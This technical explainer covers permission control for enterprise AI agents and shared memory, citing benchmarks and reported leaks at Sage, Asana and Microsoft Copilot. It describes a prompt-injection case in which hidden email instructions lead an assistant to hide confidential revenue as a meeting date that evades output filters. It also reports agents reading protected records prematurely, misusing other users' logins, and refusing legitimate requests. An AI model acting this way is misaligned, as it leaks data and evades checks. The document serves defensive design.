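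A service account suits a scheduled job that runs without a user's question, such as a nightly count of documents. The company still has to decide who may read the output.

### The confused deputy

An agent that uses broad rights for someone who lacks them is a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let o be an object, r an operation on it and Priv(X) the set of rights that X holds. A user U and a deputy D produce the problem if

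(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

and D performs r on o because U asked for something. Here o is the HR memo, r is reading, U is the engineer and D is the agent.

The classic example is a compiler, a program that translates code. It had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a modern version, in which a user without access to the HR database asks an agent for all employee salaries. An engineer can also ask about bonuses in good faith and still receive the memo.

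"Confused deputy" also has a narrower meaning in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP's *Security Best Practices* uses the term mainly for a server that connects many client programs to another company's service under a single identity, so that a user's consent for one client can end up applying to another. The remedy is separate consent for each client, which is useful but doesn't determine whether the engineer may read the HR memo. A builder should therefore ask which problem a "confused deputy protection" solves.

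### Carrying the user's identity through a chain of tools

To search with the engineer's rights, the search service has to identify the engineer as the person asking. Many companies do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access to a service on a user's behalf. The program presents a token, which is data issued by a trusted authorisation server to show what access the program has.

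*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation, where the agent becomes indistinguishable from the engineer, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token can identify both of them. Either way, the search can be limited to the 2,000 chunks the engineer has permission to read, but after impersonation the search service's logs can't show whether the engineer or the agent opened a document. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds that agents often impersonate users and recommends delegation instead.

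With delegation, the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the engineer's token. The server then issues a new token that identifies the engineer and the agent in separate fields (*AI Identity*, 2026). The agent presents this token to the search service, which looks up the engineer's permissions and uses them to filter the search.

If the search service also has to check a document in SharePoint, it needs another token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens that the authorisation server did not issue for it, and forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to the next service. Without these rules, an attacker who took over one tool could use the tokens that tool received to reach everything else the engineer can use.

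A token carries an identity, but the search service still has to apply that identity's permissions. A service that accepts the engineer's token and then reads the index through its own unrestricted account is still a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification made authorisation optional, so a tool that supports MCP does not necessarily check who is asking.

Permissions are harder to limit when agents delegate to other agents in a long chain. Suppose the engineer's agent asks a second agent to find the holiday policy. The second agent needs one document, but a token with all of the engineer's reading rights gives it access to 2,000 chunks. Jones and colleagues' standard lets a program request a narrower token. However, *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't make rights shrink at each step, and that a token allowing an agent to read documents and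 send email doesn't stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) says that existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom when the chain crosses company boundaries.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agent authorization. It recommends that every consequential action be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. The paper also separates the user's rights from the operator's policy. A company may forbid its agent from opening payroll files even for HR staff, so the agent should be able to do only what the user's rights and the company's policy both allow.

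### Leaving the decision to the model

A company could instead give the agent broad access and expect the language model to work out what each person may see. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this approach with 100 pairs of simulated business tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but a fact in the company's records makes it authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient may open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. The simulated systems carry out any call the agent makes, and a program scores the calls and their results.

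A model passes a pair only if it does no harm in either half and completes the authorised work. A model that refuses everything or obeys everything therefore scores zero. Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations, four of which appear in the table.

| Model | Pairs passed | Unauthorised requests where the only violation was reading a protected record | Unauthorised requests that led to a harmful action or disclosure | Authorised requests that the model refused or deferred |
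|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |

The two leading models are statistically tied but fail in opposite ways. Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a prohibited action, but it often opened the protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. GPT-6.2 Astra usually checked first but refused almost a third of legitimate requests.

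Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations on unauthorised requests were reads made too early, and about four in five of those happened at the agent's first step. There were 1,115 violations in 3,082 runs with unauthorised requests, so an early read occurred in roughly 28% of those runs. The 78.3% figure also depends on the choice of tasks. On the 42 pairs that restrict reading, Gemini 4 Neon read too early in 81.7% of unauthorised cases and GPT-6.2 Astra in 13.5%.

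If an agent reads a record but then refuses the request, the requester may never see the record. Zhao and Lin still count the read as a violation. Without that rule, Gemini 4 Neon would have passed 92.7% of pairs. The rule seems right for a search agent, because a chunk that enters the prompt can influence every later step and may end up in logs.

Zhao and Lin then wrote a separate set of tasks and finalized it before running any model. On the 12 tasks that restrict reading, four models had pass rates between 30.6% and 86.1% without help. A checklist of about sixty words, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm but not the answers, raised this to between 97.2% and 100%, so the models could apply the rules once told which ones mattered.

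This evidence is encouraging but limited. Over the full set of 24 tasks, only Doubao's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each checklist was also written for a specific task, and a company can't write one for every question its employees might ask. Zhao and Lin did not test a general instruction such as "check permission first".

Protecting the HR memo doesn't need to depend on the model's judgement, because the agent's search service can compare the engineer's department with the memo's ACL and withhold the memo whatever the model does. Some of the benchmark's conditions, such as whether a customer has consented, don't appear in an ordinary ACL, so the model's judgement matters more for those. Zhao and Lin treat that judgement as one layer of defence and consider enforcement by the business systems necessary.

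### When several people read the answer

The engineer's rights are the right choice when the engineer is the only reader. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that they are not enough when others will see the result. The paper, by researchers at Microsoft, proposes that an assistant use a document only if every participant may read it. For participants u₁ to uₙ, the documents available to the search are

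allowed(u₁) ∩ allowed(u₂) ∩ … ∩ allowed(uₙ)

The participants include everyone who will receive the output. For an email, this means all recipients, including those copied in. For a shared document, it means everyone who can open it, so an agent helping to write a company-wide page may use only the 1,000 company-wide chunks.

Bhatt and colleagues describe how an email assistant could leak confidential information. Bob sends Alice a message containing hidden instructions. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds a project's confidential revenue of $7 million in her files and proposes meeting on 7 May. Alice approves the harmless-looking draft, and Bob reads the figure from the date. The assistant used only documents that Alice was allowed to read, so a filter based on her rights would not have stopped the leak. A filter that looks for confidential words in the draft would probably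 have missed it too.

This is a constructed scenario, and the paper reports no success rates for such attacks. The case for the rule is mainly logical. If the revenue never enters the prompt, the model can't pass it on, whatever Bob writes. The guarantee requires correct permissions and a complete list of readers, and it doesn't cover someone who later forwards the answer. Bhatt and colleagues leave ACLs that change or contain errors to further work. They also did not measure how many useful answers a group would lose, which is probably what a company would most want to know before adopting the rule.

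The paper applies the same rule to fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own documents. Only people allowed to read all of those documents may use the resulting model. Microsoft offers this approach in its Copilot Tuning product, which is evidence that the rule is practical for choosing training documents but doesn't show that it is practical for searches in a busy group chat.

As an exception to the rule, the assistant may use a document that Bob can't read if Alice reviews drafts before sending them and explicitly consents to its use. To consent, Alice has to know which documents the assistant wants to use, because reading the draft may not be enough to reveal a problem. In the revenue example, she reviewed the draft and saw nothing wrong with it.

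### What Copilot does in a group chat

Microsoft's Copilot assistant can join group chats in Teams, the company's messaging product. According to Topedia's *Adding Copilot as a participant in Teams chats* (2026), it draws on the sources available to the person who asks. Microsoft says the whole group sees the answer immediately if every member can access the sources. Otherwise, only the asker sees a preview, which they can approve for the group or reject. If they reject it, everyone sees a message that the response could not be shared at this time.

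Copilot searches with the asker's rights and compares them with the group's before displaying the answer. In the example chat, the engineer could get an answer from engineering documents and decide whether to share it with the HR colleague. This allows more answers than a search limited to the 1,000 shared chunks.

However, protection then depends on the asker's judgement. The preview lets the asker catch an obvious mistake, such as a salary in plain view, but someone checking only the text could miss a hidden message like the one in Bhatt and colleagues' example. Approval also lets anyone who can read a document share its contents, though an HR employee, for example, may be allowed only to read it. The rejection message can also reveal a little, because the group may guess that the answer drew on something restricted.

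Microsoft says that Teams Mode, which turns a Copilot conversation into a group chat, also applies each participant's existing permissions. It shows the asker a preview when a response may use their personal memory, which is information Copilot has kept from earlier conversations.

### One agent with everyone's secrets

Some shared agents hold confidential information for several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) introduces Muses-Bench, a benchmark that includes this case. The agent has a confidential item in its context and a list of the users who may receive it. It should give the item to those users and withhold it from everyone else, including people who falsely claim authority or apply pressure over several messages.

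*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) reports that, of more than twenty models tested, only GPT-5.2 disclosed nothing to unauthorised users. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score on a fixed set of conversations would not guarantee the same result with the next user.

In Fan and colleagues' system, software outside the model works out each user's permissions before the model runs. It then gives each user a separate model session containing only what that user may know, and checks the reply before sending it. On four models, this stopped all disclosures in the access-control tests. It also raised the utility score, which reflects whether authorised users get what they are entitled to, by 0.28 to 0.39.

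The claim that the resulting permission boundaries are unbreakable is too strong. The final check looks for known confidential strings, so an agent could get a forbidden "$7 million" past it by disguising the figure as "7 May". The separate sessions are more dependable than this check because a session can't leak a secret it never receives.

### When agents pass information to each other

Even if a search is correctly filtered, the agent can leak the results in the next step. Suppose an HR employee asks an agent to plan the bonus announcement. The agent uses the employee's permissions to read the HR memo, then sends a summary that includes the bonus amounts to a company-wide scheduling agent that needs only the date.

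Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied this kind of leak in 485 scenarios with no attacker. They ran each scenario with different arrangements of agents and tracked messages, tool calls, shared memory, logs and other places where protected values could appear. As the arrangements became more complex, disclosure to agents added to the original pair rose from 0% to 52.2%.

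Leakage to added agents was necessarily zero in the smallest arrangement, which had none. Once agents were added, ordinary cooperation often passed protected values to them. The overall share of runs with visible leaks stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so a company that tracked only that number would have missed the change in who received the information. The software framework connecting the agents mattered even more. With the arrangement held constant, leakage differed by a factor of about 150 between frameworks.

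Checking only an agent's final answer misses many leaks of protected information. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite AgentLeak, an earlier study in which internal messages and shared memory leaked protected information at 2.1 times the rate of the final output. Auditing only the final output missed 41.7% of violations.

The paper's own defence, RECONS, looks for protected values in each message and removes or disguises them only if the recipient is not permitted to receive them. The table compares this with removing every detected value.

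| Defence | Protected values still disclosed | Authorised disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not applicable |
| Remove every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Taking the recipient into account preserved far more legitimate work, with almost the same protection. But more than a quarter of the protected values still got through, 95.5% of them because the detector didn't recognise the value. Answer filters have the same weakness. A company can avoid much of it by treating messages like summaries, so that only people permitted to read the memo can read messages based on it. The scheduling agent would then receive nothing until somebody with authority released the date.

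This works while one company controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. Once the company's agent has sent text to a supplier's agent, the company can't enforce its list of who may read it, so it has to check permissions before sending.

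### Many groups and many searches

The experiments above measured agents' behaviour on invented tasks. None measured how group permissions perform across a large company's documents. The estimates below are calculations for the example company.

Group chats in this company need only ten sets of permitted chunks. A chat within one department may use that department's chunks and the company-wide ones. Every other chat may use only the company-wide chunks. If each pair of departments also shared some documents, the company would need 36 more sets, or 46 in total. Sharing individual files with named colleagues would add many more.

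The software can apply all the participants' permissions as filters to an existing index instead of building one for each of these sets. But in a single shared index, a chat across two departments may be allowed to use only 10% of the chunks. If permission is unrelated to relevance, a system that filters after the search must fetch 100 chunks to get ten permitted ones on average, compared with 50 for the engineer alone.

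The larger problem is that little may be left to search. Adding a contractor who can read only 20 chunks leaves the group at most 20 to search, and adding a customer may leave none. The assistant could still answer from public information or reply privately to the person who asked.

Agents also search more often than people do. The model solutions in DeputyBench read records about five times per task. If each search has an independent probability v of returning an unauthorised chunk, the probability that a task with n searches returns at least one is

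1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

| Searches per task | Tasks with a violation if 1% of searches have one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |

Real errors are not independent, so the true figures could differ a good deal. For example, a wrongly labelled HR memo may appear in every search about bonuses and in none about build servers. The table still shows why a query violation rate that looks small for a search box may be unacceptable for an agent, and why a tester should also count violations per task.

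Checking every search adds little delay by comparison. Each check took 0.04 seconds in the SpiceDB demonstration, so 20 checks one after another would take 0.8 seconds.

### Rights that change during a task

An agent may work for hours, and the engineer may change departments in the meantime. The standard by Jones and colleagues describes token exchange as a one-time event, so if an administrator cancels the engineer's original token, the tokens that the agent obtained with it don't automatically stop working. Short lifetimes limit how long the agent can keep using the engineer's old permissions, and the token in the standard's example is valid for one minute.

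The token's contents also affect how soon a permission change applies. If the token lists the engineer's groups, the search service may use the old list until the token expires. If it contains only the engineer's identity and the service looks up permissions at every search, the change applies as soon as the permission data is updated. Surapani and colleagues favour checking each access as it happens over relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

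Some tasks need more rights partway through. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision of MCP clarifies how a program can request additional rights while keeping those it has already requested. This prevents a long task from failing halfway. But an agent that adds rights without giving any up may finish with far more access than its last step requires.

Changing the token that a search carries does not remove chunks the model has already read. If the engineer loses access to a project plan at noon, text from the plan may still be in the agent's prompt at one o'clock. Similarly, when someone from finance joins a chat between two engineers, new searches can immediately be limited to documents that all three may read, but the agent's context still contains engineering documents. The safest response is to start a new session with only the material that all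 three may read, though the agent then loses some of its work.

### Answers that nobody is allowed to assemble

Suppose an HR employee and a finance employee together ask an agent whether this year's bonuses fit the budget. Only HR may read the bonus amounts, and only finance may read the forecast. A search with either person's rights finds only one of the two, and a search limited to the rights they share finds neither. The service account can find both, which makes it tempting to use.

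*Beyond Document Retrieval* lists three ways to handle a question when the user is allowed to see only part of the answer. The agent can refuse, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask the user to narrow the question, but none of these options answers the budget question. In a test with 21 invented questions, an agent that queried the data directly broke the access policy seven times, and one that checked the policy first never broke it. The test is small, but it shows that checking first can work without making the agent's remaining answers less accurate.

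If the owners of both documents approved, a separate program could compare the two totals and return only yes or no. The language model and the employees would never see the figures. Approving this one calculation is much safer than giving the agent access to both departments' documents.

Even approved answers can reveal too much when combined. If HR reports total bonuses of 40,000 euros for a team of ten, and 36,000 after Dana leaves, anyone who sees both figures knows that Dana's bonus was 4,000. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe experiments by Patil and colleagues in which an attacker combined harmless answers from several agents to work out facts that none of them had stated. Asking the models to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of these attempts.

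Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. For now, a company can record the totals it releases and have the data's owners review each new total against that record.

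## Shared memory for agents that serve several people

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to explain the same project twice. Often a language model picks out the facts worth keeping and writes them as short texts, which the software embeds and searches like chunks of documents. When one agent serves several people, a note made for one of them can turn up in an answer to another.

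### How a fact leaves the HR memo

Suppose an HR employee asks the company's assistant to help plan the bonus announcement. The assistant searches with the employee's permissions and finds the HR memo. It then saves a note that Dana's bonus is 4,000 euros, payable in March. A week later, an engineer asks when bonuses will arrive. The document search correctly leaves out the memo, but the note has no ACL, so the memory search returns it and the assistant adds it to the prompt.

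Both document searches worked correctly. The leak began when the software saved text from the restricted memo in a note without recording who may read it. If HR later deletes the memo or narrows its ACL, the note doesn't change. The note is also about a dozen words long, and embedding inversion works best on short texts.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, finds that current frameworks either let all agents share one memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own, which stops agents from learning from each other. Separate memories for each agent wouldn't help in this example, because the HR employee and the engineer use the same agent. The software has to separate notes by who may read them.

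Adding a user's name to each note isn't enough to control who can read it. Neo4j, a graph database company, warns in its memory product's documentation, *Cross-agent memory sharing*, that a field in a note's metadata does not automatically filter every read. One of the product's message searches accepts a session identifier but doesn't use it to restrict the results. Neo4j also warns against trying to fix this by filtering a short list of results in application code.

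### What models disclose from a shared memory

*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants that share one memory among many people. It contains 91 invented episodes set in hospitals, offices, universities and households. An episode averages 223 messages and 13 participants, who state facts, correct them, change who may know them and ask the assistant to forget some. Across all episodes, a participant asks a question at each of 2,218 checkpoints.

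The checkpoints fall into three groups of similar size. In the first, an authorised person should get a complete and current answer. In the second, the assistant should withhold something from the person asking. In the third, it should neither reveal nor confirm a fact that somebody has asked it to delete. The benchmark combines the results into one score:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

Here U is the share of useful answers, A is the share of access tests with a violation, and F is the share of deletion tests in which the assistant revealed the deleted fact. Because the score is a product, an assistant can't make up for leaks by being helpful, or for useless answers by refusing everything.

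The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory. Each retrieval method fetched up to 20 earlier messages.

| Setting | Memory | Useful answers | Access violations | Deleted facts given away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| Medical | Ordinary retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Medical | Retrieval with policy data | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
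| Office | Full history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Office | Ordinary retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Office | Retrieval with policy data | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |

In the medical setting, policy data more than halved the violations but also removed over two-fifths of the useful answers. In one published example, this kind of system refused to show a pharmacist a medication card they were entitled to see. In the office setting, violations fell by a third with no loss of usefulness, so better access control doesn't always make an assistant less useful.

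Putting the full history in the prompt looks like the best choice in the medical setting, but in the office setting it led to a violation in a third of the access tests. It also wouldn't work for a company's memory over several years. The benchmark's prompts held at most the 300 most recent messages, and this method gives the model every secret in that history, whoever is asking.

The model always received the access rules and the identity of the person asking, but with ordinary retrieval it still disclosed protected information in a quarter of the medical access tests. Many of the failures in the medical tests came from plausible requests rather than blunt ones. For example, when a relative asked which of two specialties a patient's chart belonged to, two memory systems labelled their answers as redacted but still named a specialty.

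In these tests, "policy-aware" retrieval meant that the test software attached access data to the stored messages, used it to narrow the search and made the relevant rules prominent in the prompt. The model's output then determined what was disclosed. No database enforced the permissions, so the 10.9% violation rate is weak evidence about systems whose database never returns HR's notes to an engineer.

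The benchmark's rules are also harder to enforce than a typical ACL. A relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results, and a patient can change that permission mid-conversation. A filter that checks only job roles would miss such changes. For a note taken from the HR memo, though, the memo's ACL already specifies who may see it.

Violations in the medical access tests varied widely by model. With ordinary retrieval, they ranged from 12.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 59.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Stronger models have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and would probably commit fewer violations. But *Who Remembers What?*, a November 2026 paper on memory shared by several users and agents, warns that low leakage in its own tests does not justify using shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

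*GateMem* tests deletion by checking only what the assistant tells people, not whether the deleted text is still in a database, vector index, cache or summary. An assistant could pass by saying it has no memory of Dana's bonus while the note about it remains in the index.

### Two ways to reach the same note

A memory service usually lets programs search for notes by meaning and fetch a particular note by its identifier. Both operations need the same permission check. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report what happened in a live service when the check was incomplete for one of them.

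The service, MemClaw, stores notes for groups of cooperating agents, called fleets. A note can be visible to one agent, one fleet or a whole tenant. In the example company, HR's agents could form one fleet and engineering's another, both within the company's tenant. The researchers tested their own service with ArgusFleet, a program they wrote to send it requests and compare the responses with the permissions.

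On 30 May 2026, an agent was given a credential that should have let it read only its own fleet's notes, but it could still fetch another fleet's note by identifier. MemClaw correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the note checked only the tenant. Anyone in the company who had a note's identifier could therefore read the note. This is risky because identifiers can easily end up in logs, links or other notes.

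The service's operators fixed the problem the next day. In a new test, all 36 forbidden requests failed, and all 36 requests from agents with permission to read across fleets succeeded. The service now answers forbidden requests with "not found" so that it doesn't confirm the note exists.

In 72 of 164 tests (43.9%), a search returned a note that the agent named in the test should not have seen. These searches used a tenant-wide key, which is meant to reach every fleet, and asked the service to limit the results to the agent's fleet. The tests therefore show that naming a fleet in the search request did not reliably keep other fleets' notes out. They don't measure what an agent could find with its own restricted credential.

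Some of the 72 results may come from searches that a fleet filter would not block. In 20 of the 164 tests, an agent looked for a private note that belonged to another agent in its own fleet. Even if all 20 of those searches returned the note, at least 52 of the other 144 (36%) returned one from a different fleet, which a strict fleet filter would have prevented.

A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other fleets. The two results are hard to reconcile, so a company considering such a service should run its own searches with each agent's real credential. Margalit and colleagues also state that MemClaw rejects requests for another tenant's notes on both routes, but they ran all their tests inside one tenant, so they did not measure this.

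In the test, MemClaw preserved the links between notes. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four notes, each recording the note it came from, and could trace every chain back to its start with the correct writer at each step. A permission check on derived notes needs this record. But the test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service keeps them but doesn't show whether an agent would record them.

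Corrections caused more trouble because MemClaw rejects a new note that closely resembles an existing one before checking whether the two contradict each other. A correction often repeats most of the original wording. If finance moves the bonus date from March to April, the service could reject the new note as a duplicate and keep the old date. It rejected 206 of 400 notes in this test, although some were near-duplicates because the test texts were so alike. When it accepted both versions, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases.

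### Recording who may read a note

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that keeps private notes for each user and notes shared with other users who qualify. One set of permissions records which agents each user may use, and another records which resources, such as databases or folders, each agent may access. Both sets can change over time. Each note permanently records when it was created, which user it came from, which agents produced it and which resources they used.

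When agent a serves user u at time t, the notes it can potentially read are

M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

Here A(m) is the set of agents that helped produce note m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may currently use. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce the note, and R(a, t) is the set that agent a may currently access. If an administrator withdraws the agent's access to the HR folder, the agent immediately loses access to the shared notes that drew on that folder, and no one has to find and delete them.

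Checking whether a user may use an agent, and whether that agent may access the source folder, works well if HR has its own agent. The note about Dana's bonus lists that agent as its source, so an engineer who may not use the agent can't retrieve the note. The checks work much less well with one assistant for the whole company. The engineer may use the assistant, and the assistant may access the HR folder, so the engineer can retrieve a shared note about Dana's bonus.

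The second test checks the agent's rights to the folder, not the engineer's, which creates the same confused deputy problem as searching with a service account. The company could prevent this by keeping the note private to the HR employee or by adding a stricter rule for reading, and Rezazadeh and colleagues allow both kinds of rule to depend on the user. The basic formula alone doesn't provide this protection, though a builder could easily assume it does.

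Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, starts from the people in a conversation instead. The design is for a personal agent that talks to other people on its owner's behalf. Each note carries an audience, which is the set of people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the note later only if everyone then present belongs to that audience. For a set of current participants V and an audience A, the test is

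V ⊆ A

Suppose the agent belongs to an HR manager. It learns Dana's bonus in a conversation with Dana, and the new payday in a group chat with Dana and an engineer. It then writes a summary of both. The table shows which notes it may use in later conversations.

| Note | Audience, besides the HR manager | Conversation with Dana | Conversation with the engineer | Group chat with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
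| Dana's bonus | Dana | Yes | No | No |
| The new payday | Dana and the engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Dana | Yes | No | No |

A separate memory for each conversation would also keep the bonus private, but the agent couldn't remind the engineer of the payday they had both discussed. The summary follows the same rule as summaries of several documents, so only people in every source's audience may receive it. The software can instead write a separate summary for each audience, or none if it doesn't know all the sources.

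The owner can explicitly approve a wider audience for a note, but notes derived from it do not inherit that approval. If the software can't determine who is present, the agent may use only public notes. The software applies these rules before any notes reach the model.

Liu tested two versions on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Neither put a forbidden note into the model's prompt in 200,000 attempts, while a search without permission checks did so in 82% of its attempts. The checks also helped the agent find the right notes. In the main comparison, the top five results contained 97.2% of the relevant permitted notes with checks, 67.4% without them, and 74.0% with a separate memory for each conversation. Without checks, notes about other people took up places in the top five that permitted notes could have filled.

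Filtering after the search found just as many relevant notes, but the test made this easy because the software fetched 20 notes and at most eight misleading notes about other people competed with the right ones. In a memory with hundreds of HR notes about bonuses, filtering after the search would run short of results, as it does with documents.

Without permission checks, most prompts contained forbidden notes, but the model gave one person's fact in place of another's in only seven of 9,984 judged answers. It never made this mistake when the checks were in place. A company that tested only for this mistake would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with the unprotected memory.

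The histories were synthetic, and the search ranked notes by their words instead of their embeddings. The rankings used word statistics from the whole collection, so hidden notes could affect the scores of permitted ones. The protection also depends on matching each email address, phone number or chat account to the right person. A wrong match could give a note to the wrong reader even if the rule worked as designed.

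For a company assistant, the larger problem is that the people in a conversation may differ from the people allowed to read the document behind it. If the assistant reads the HR memo while talking to one HR employee, that employee's HR colleagues can't use the resulting note, even though they are all allowed to read the memo. If the employee later moves to engineering, they keep access to the note unless someone updates its audience. The design also lets the agent's owner see everything, and a company-wide assistant has no obvious owner.

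It would be better to control access to facts from documents with the source documents' current ACLs, and access to facts from conversations according to who the audience was. A note that combines both kinds of fact would have to satisfy both rules. *AIM*, another 2026 design, uses software to decide which memories are private and then enforces access in the index. This saves people from labelling notes by hand, but if the software mislabels a memory, the index will enforce the wrong label.

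### When the note contains a login

Notes that contain passwords may be the most dangerous. An agent that finds somebody else's bonus figure may disclose it, but with somebody else's password it can act in their account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this risk in a simulated environment with 99 users and no attacker.

One study measured separately whether another user's login reached the prompt, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed as a result. The first was very common. When all users' logins were in one memory, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 versions of the memory and search, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate memory for each user brought it to zero.

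The agents rarely used the wrong login with ordinary searches. In a deliberately difficult test, the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and supplied another person's without naming the owner. All seven agents then used the wrong login in at least 80% of runs, and the other person's account changed in up to 43% of an agent's runs. The test shows what can go wrong in bad conditions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

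Writing the owner's name clearly beside each login prevented most misuse of other people's logins. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owners, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the names and one run with them. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins was much less effective. However, when the memory held only the user's own logins, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks out of 35.

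The owner's name in a memory helps the model choose the right login but doesn't control access to it. When the memory named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. The software should therefore take the owner's identity from the authenticated session, not from what someone typed in a conversation. So and colleagues recommend this in addition to separate memories.

Ordinary tests of whether an agent completes its task can also miss this problem. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's login. In one run, it bought the requested earbuds with that person's saved card.

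A company can keep passwords out of an agent's notes so that a memory search can't return one person's password to somebody else. A separate password store can hold them and release each one only in its owner's authenticated session.

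## Publicly reported leaks, and how to test for them

Margalit and colleagues found the permission gap in MemClaw by testing their own service. Customers were the first to notice the faults in Sage's accounting assistant and Microsoft's Copilot.

### Leaks in three products

In January 2025, a customer asked Sage Copilot, an assistant for Sage's accounting software, to list recent invoices. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the assistant returned data from both the customer's own account and other customers' accounts. Sage replied that "a very small number of customers" saw unrelated business information and that the assistant exposed no invoices, as Landymore reports in *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records*. Sage took the assistant, then in early access, offline for several hours to fix it.

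The two accounts disagree about what leaked, but in both, an ordinary request exposed one tenant's information to another. Sage did not explain the cause. The assistant could have searched a shared index without a tenant filter, queried an ordinary database with the wrong customer number, or reused someone else's saved answer, so this case is not evidence of a failure in vector search.

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers' AI tools could read their Asana data. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could show one customer's data to another customer's users. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the bug was apparently there from the first release, so data could have been exposed for almost five weeks. Asana shut the server down, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June.

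Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The bug could expose task details, comments, team information and uploaded files, limited to what the MCP user had permission to see. UpGuard found no indication that anyone at another company had viewed the data, so the 1,000 are customers whose data was at risk.

Asana blamed its own code and ruled out a hack. The published accounts don't mention embeddings, and an MCP server can fetch tasks without vector search. Asana asked customers to check the data they had recently fetched and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is hard to do thoroughly if an agent has already copied the data into a summary or a saved note.

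Microsoft's bug bypassed a different kind of restriction. Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts. Customers discovered this on 21 January, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft blamed a code error and later changed the configuration for customers worldwide. When Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* appeared, Microsoft had not said how many customers the bug affected.

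Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible because the users had written the emails themselves, and an ACL check would have let them read their own drafts. The rule that failed governs what the assistant may process, regardless of who is asking. Microsoft did not connect the error to embeddings or similarity search.

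The bug did not affect inboxes, so a test that used only labelled mail in the inbox would have missed it. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the affected folders, including messages from other people.

### Stores that outsiders can reach

A permission filter protects documents only from people who go through the search. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* describes a flaw in Chroma, an open-source vector database with about 13 million downloads a month. The security company HiddenLayer reported that an attacker could take control of the server process over the network without logging in. The attacker could then read everything the process can, including HR's chunks, regardless of any role or tenant filter.

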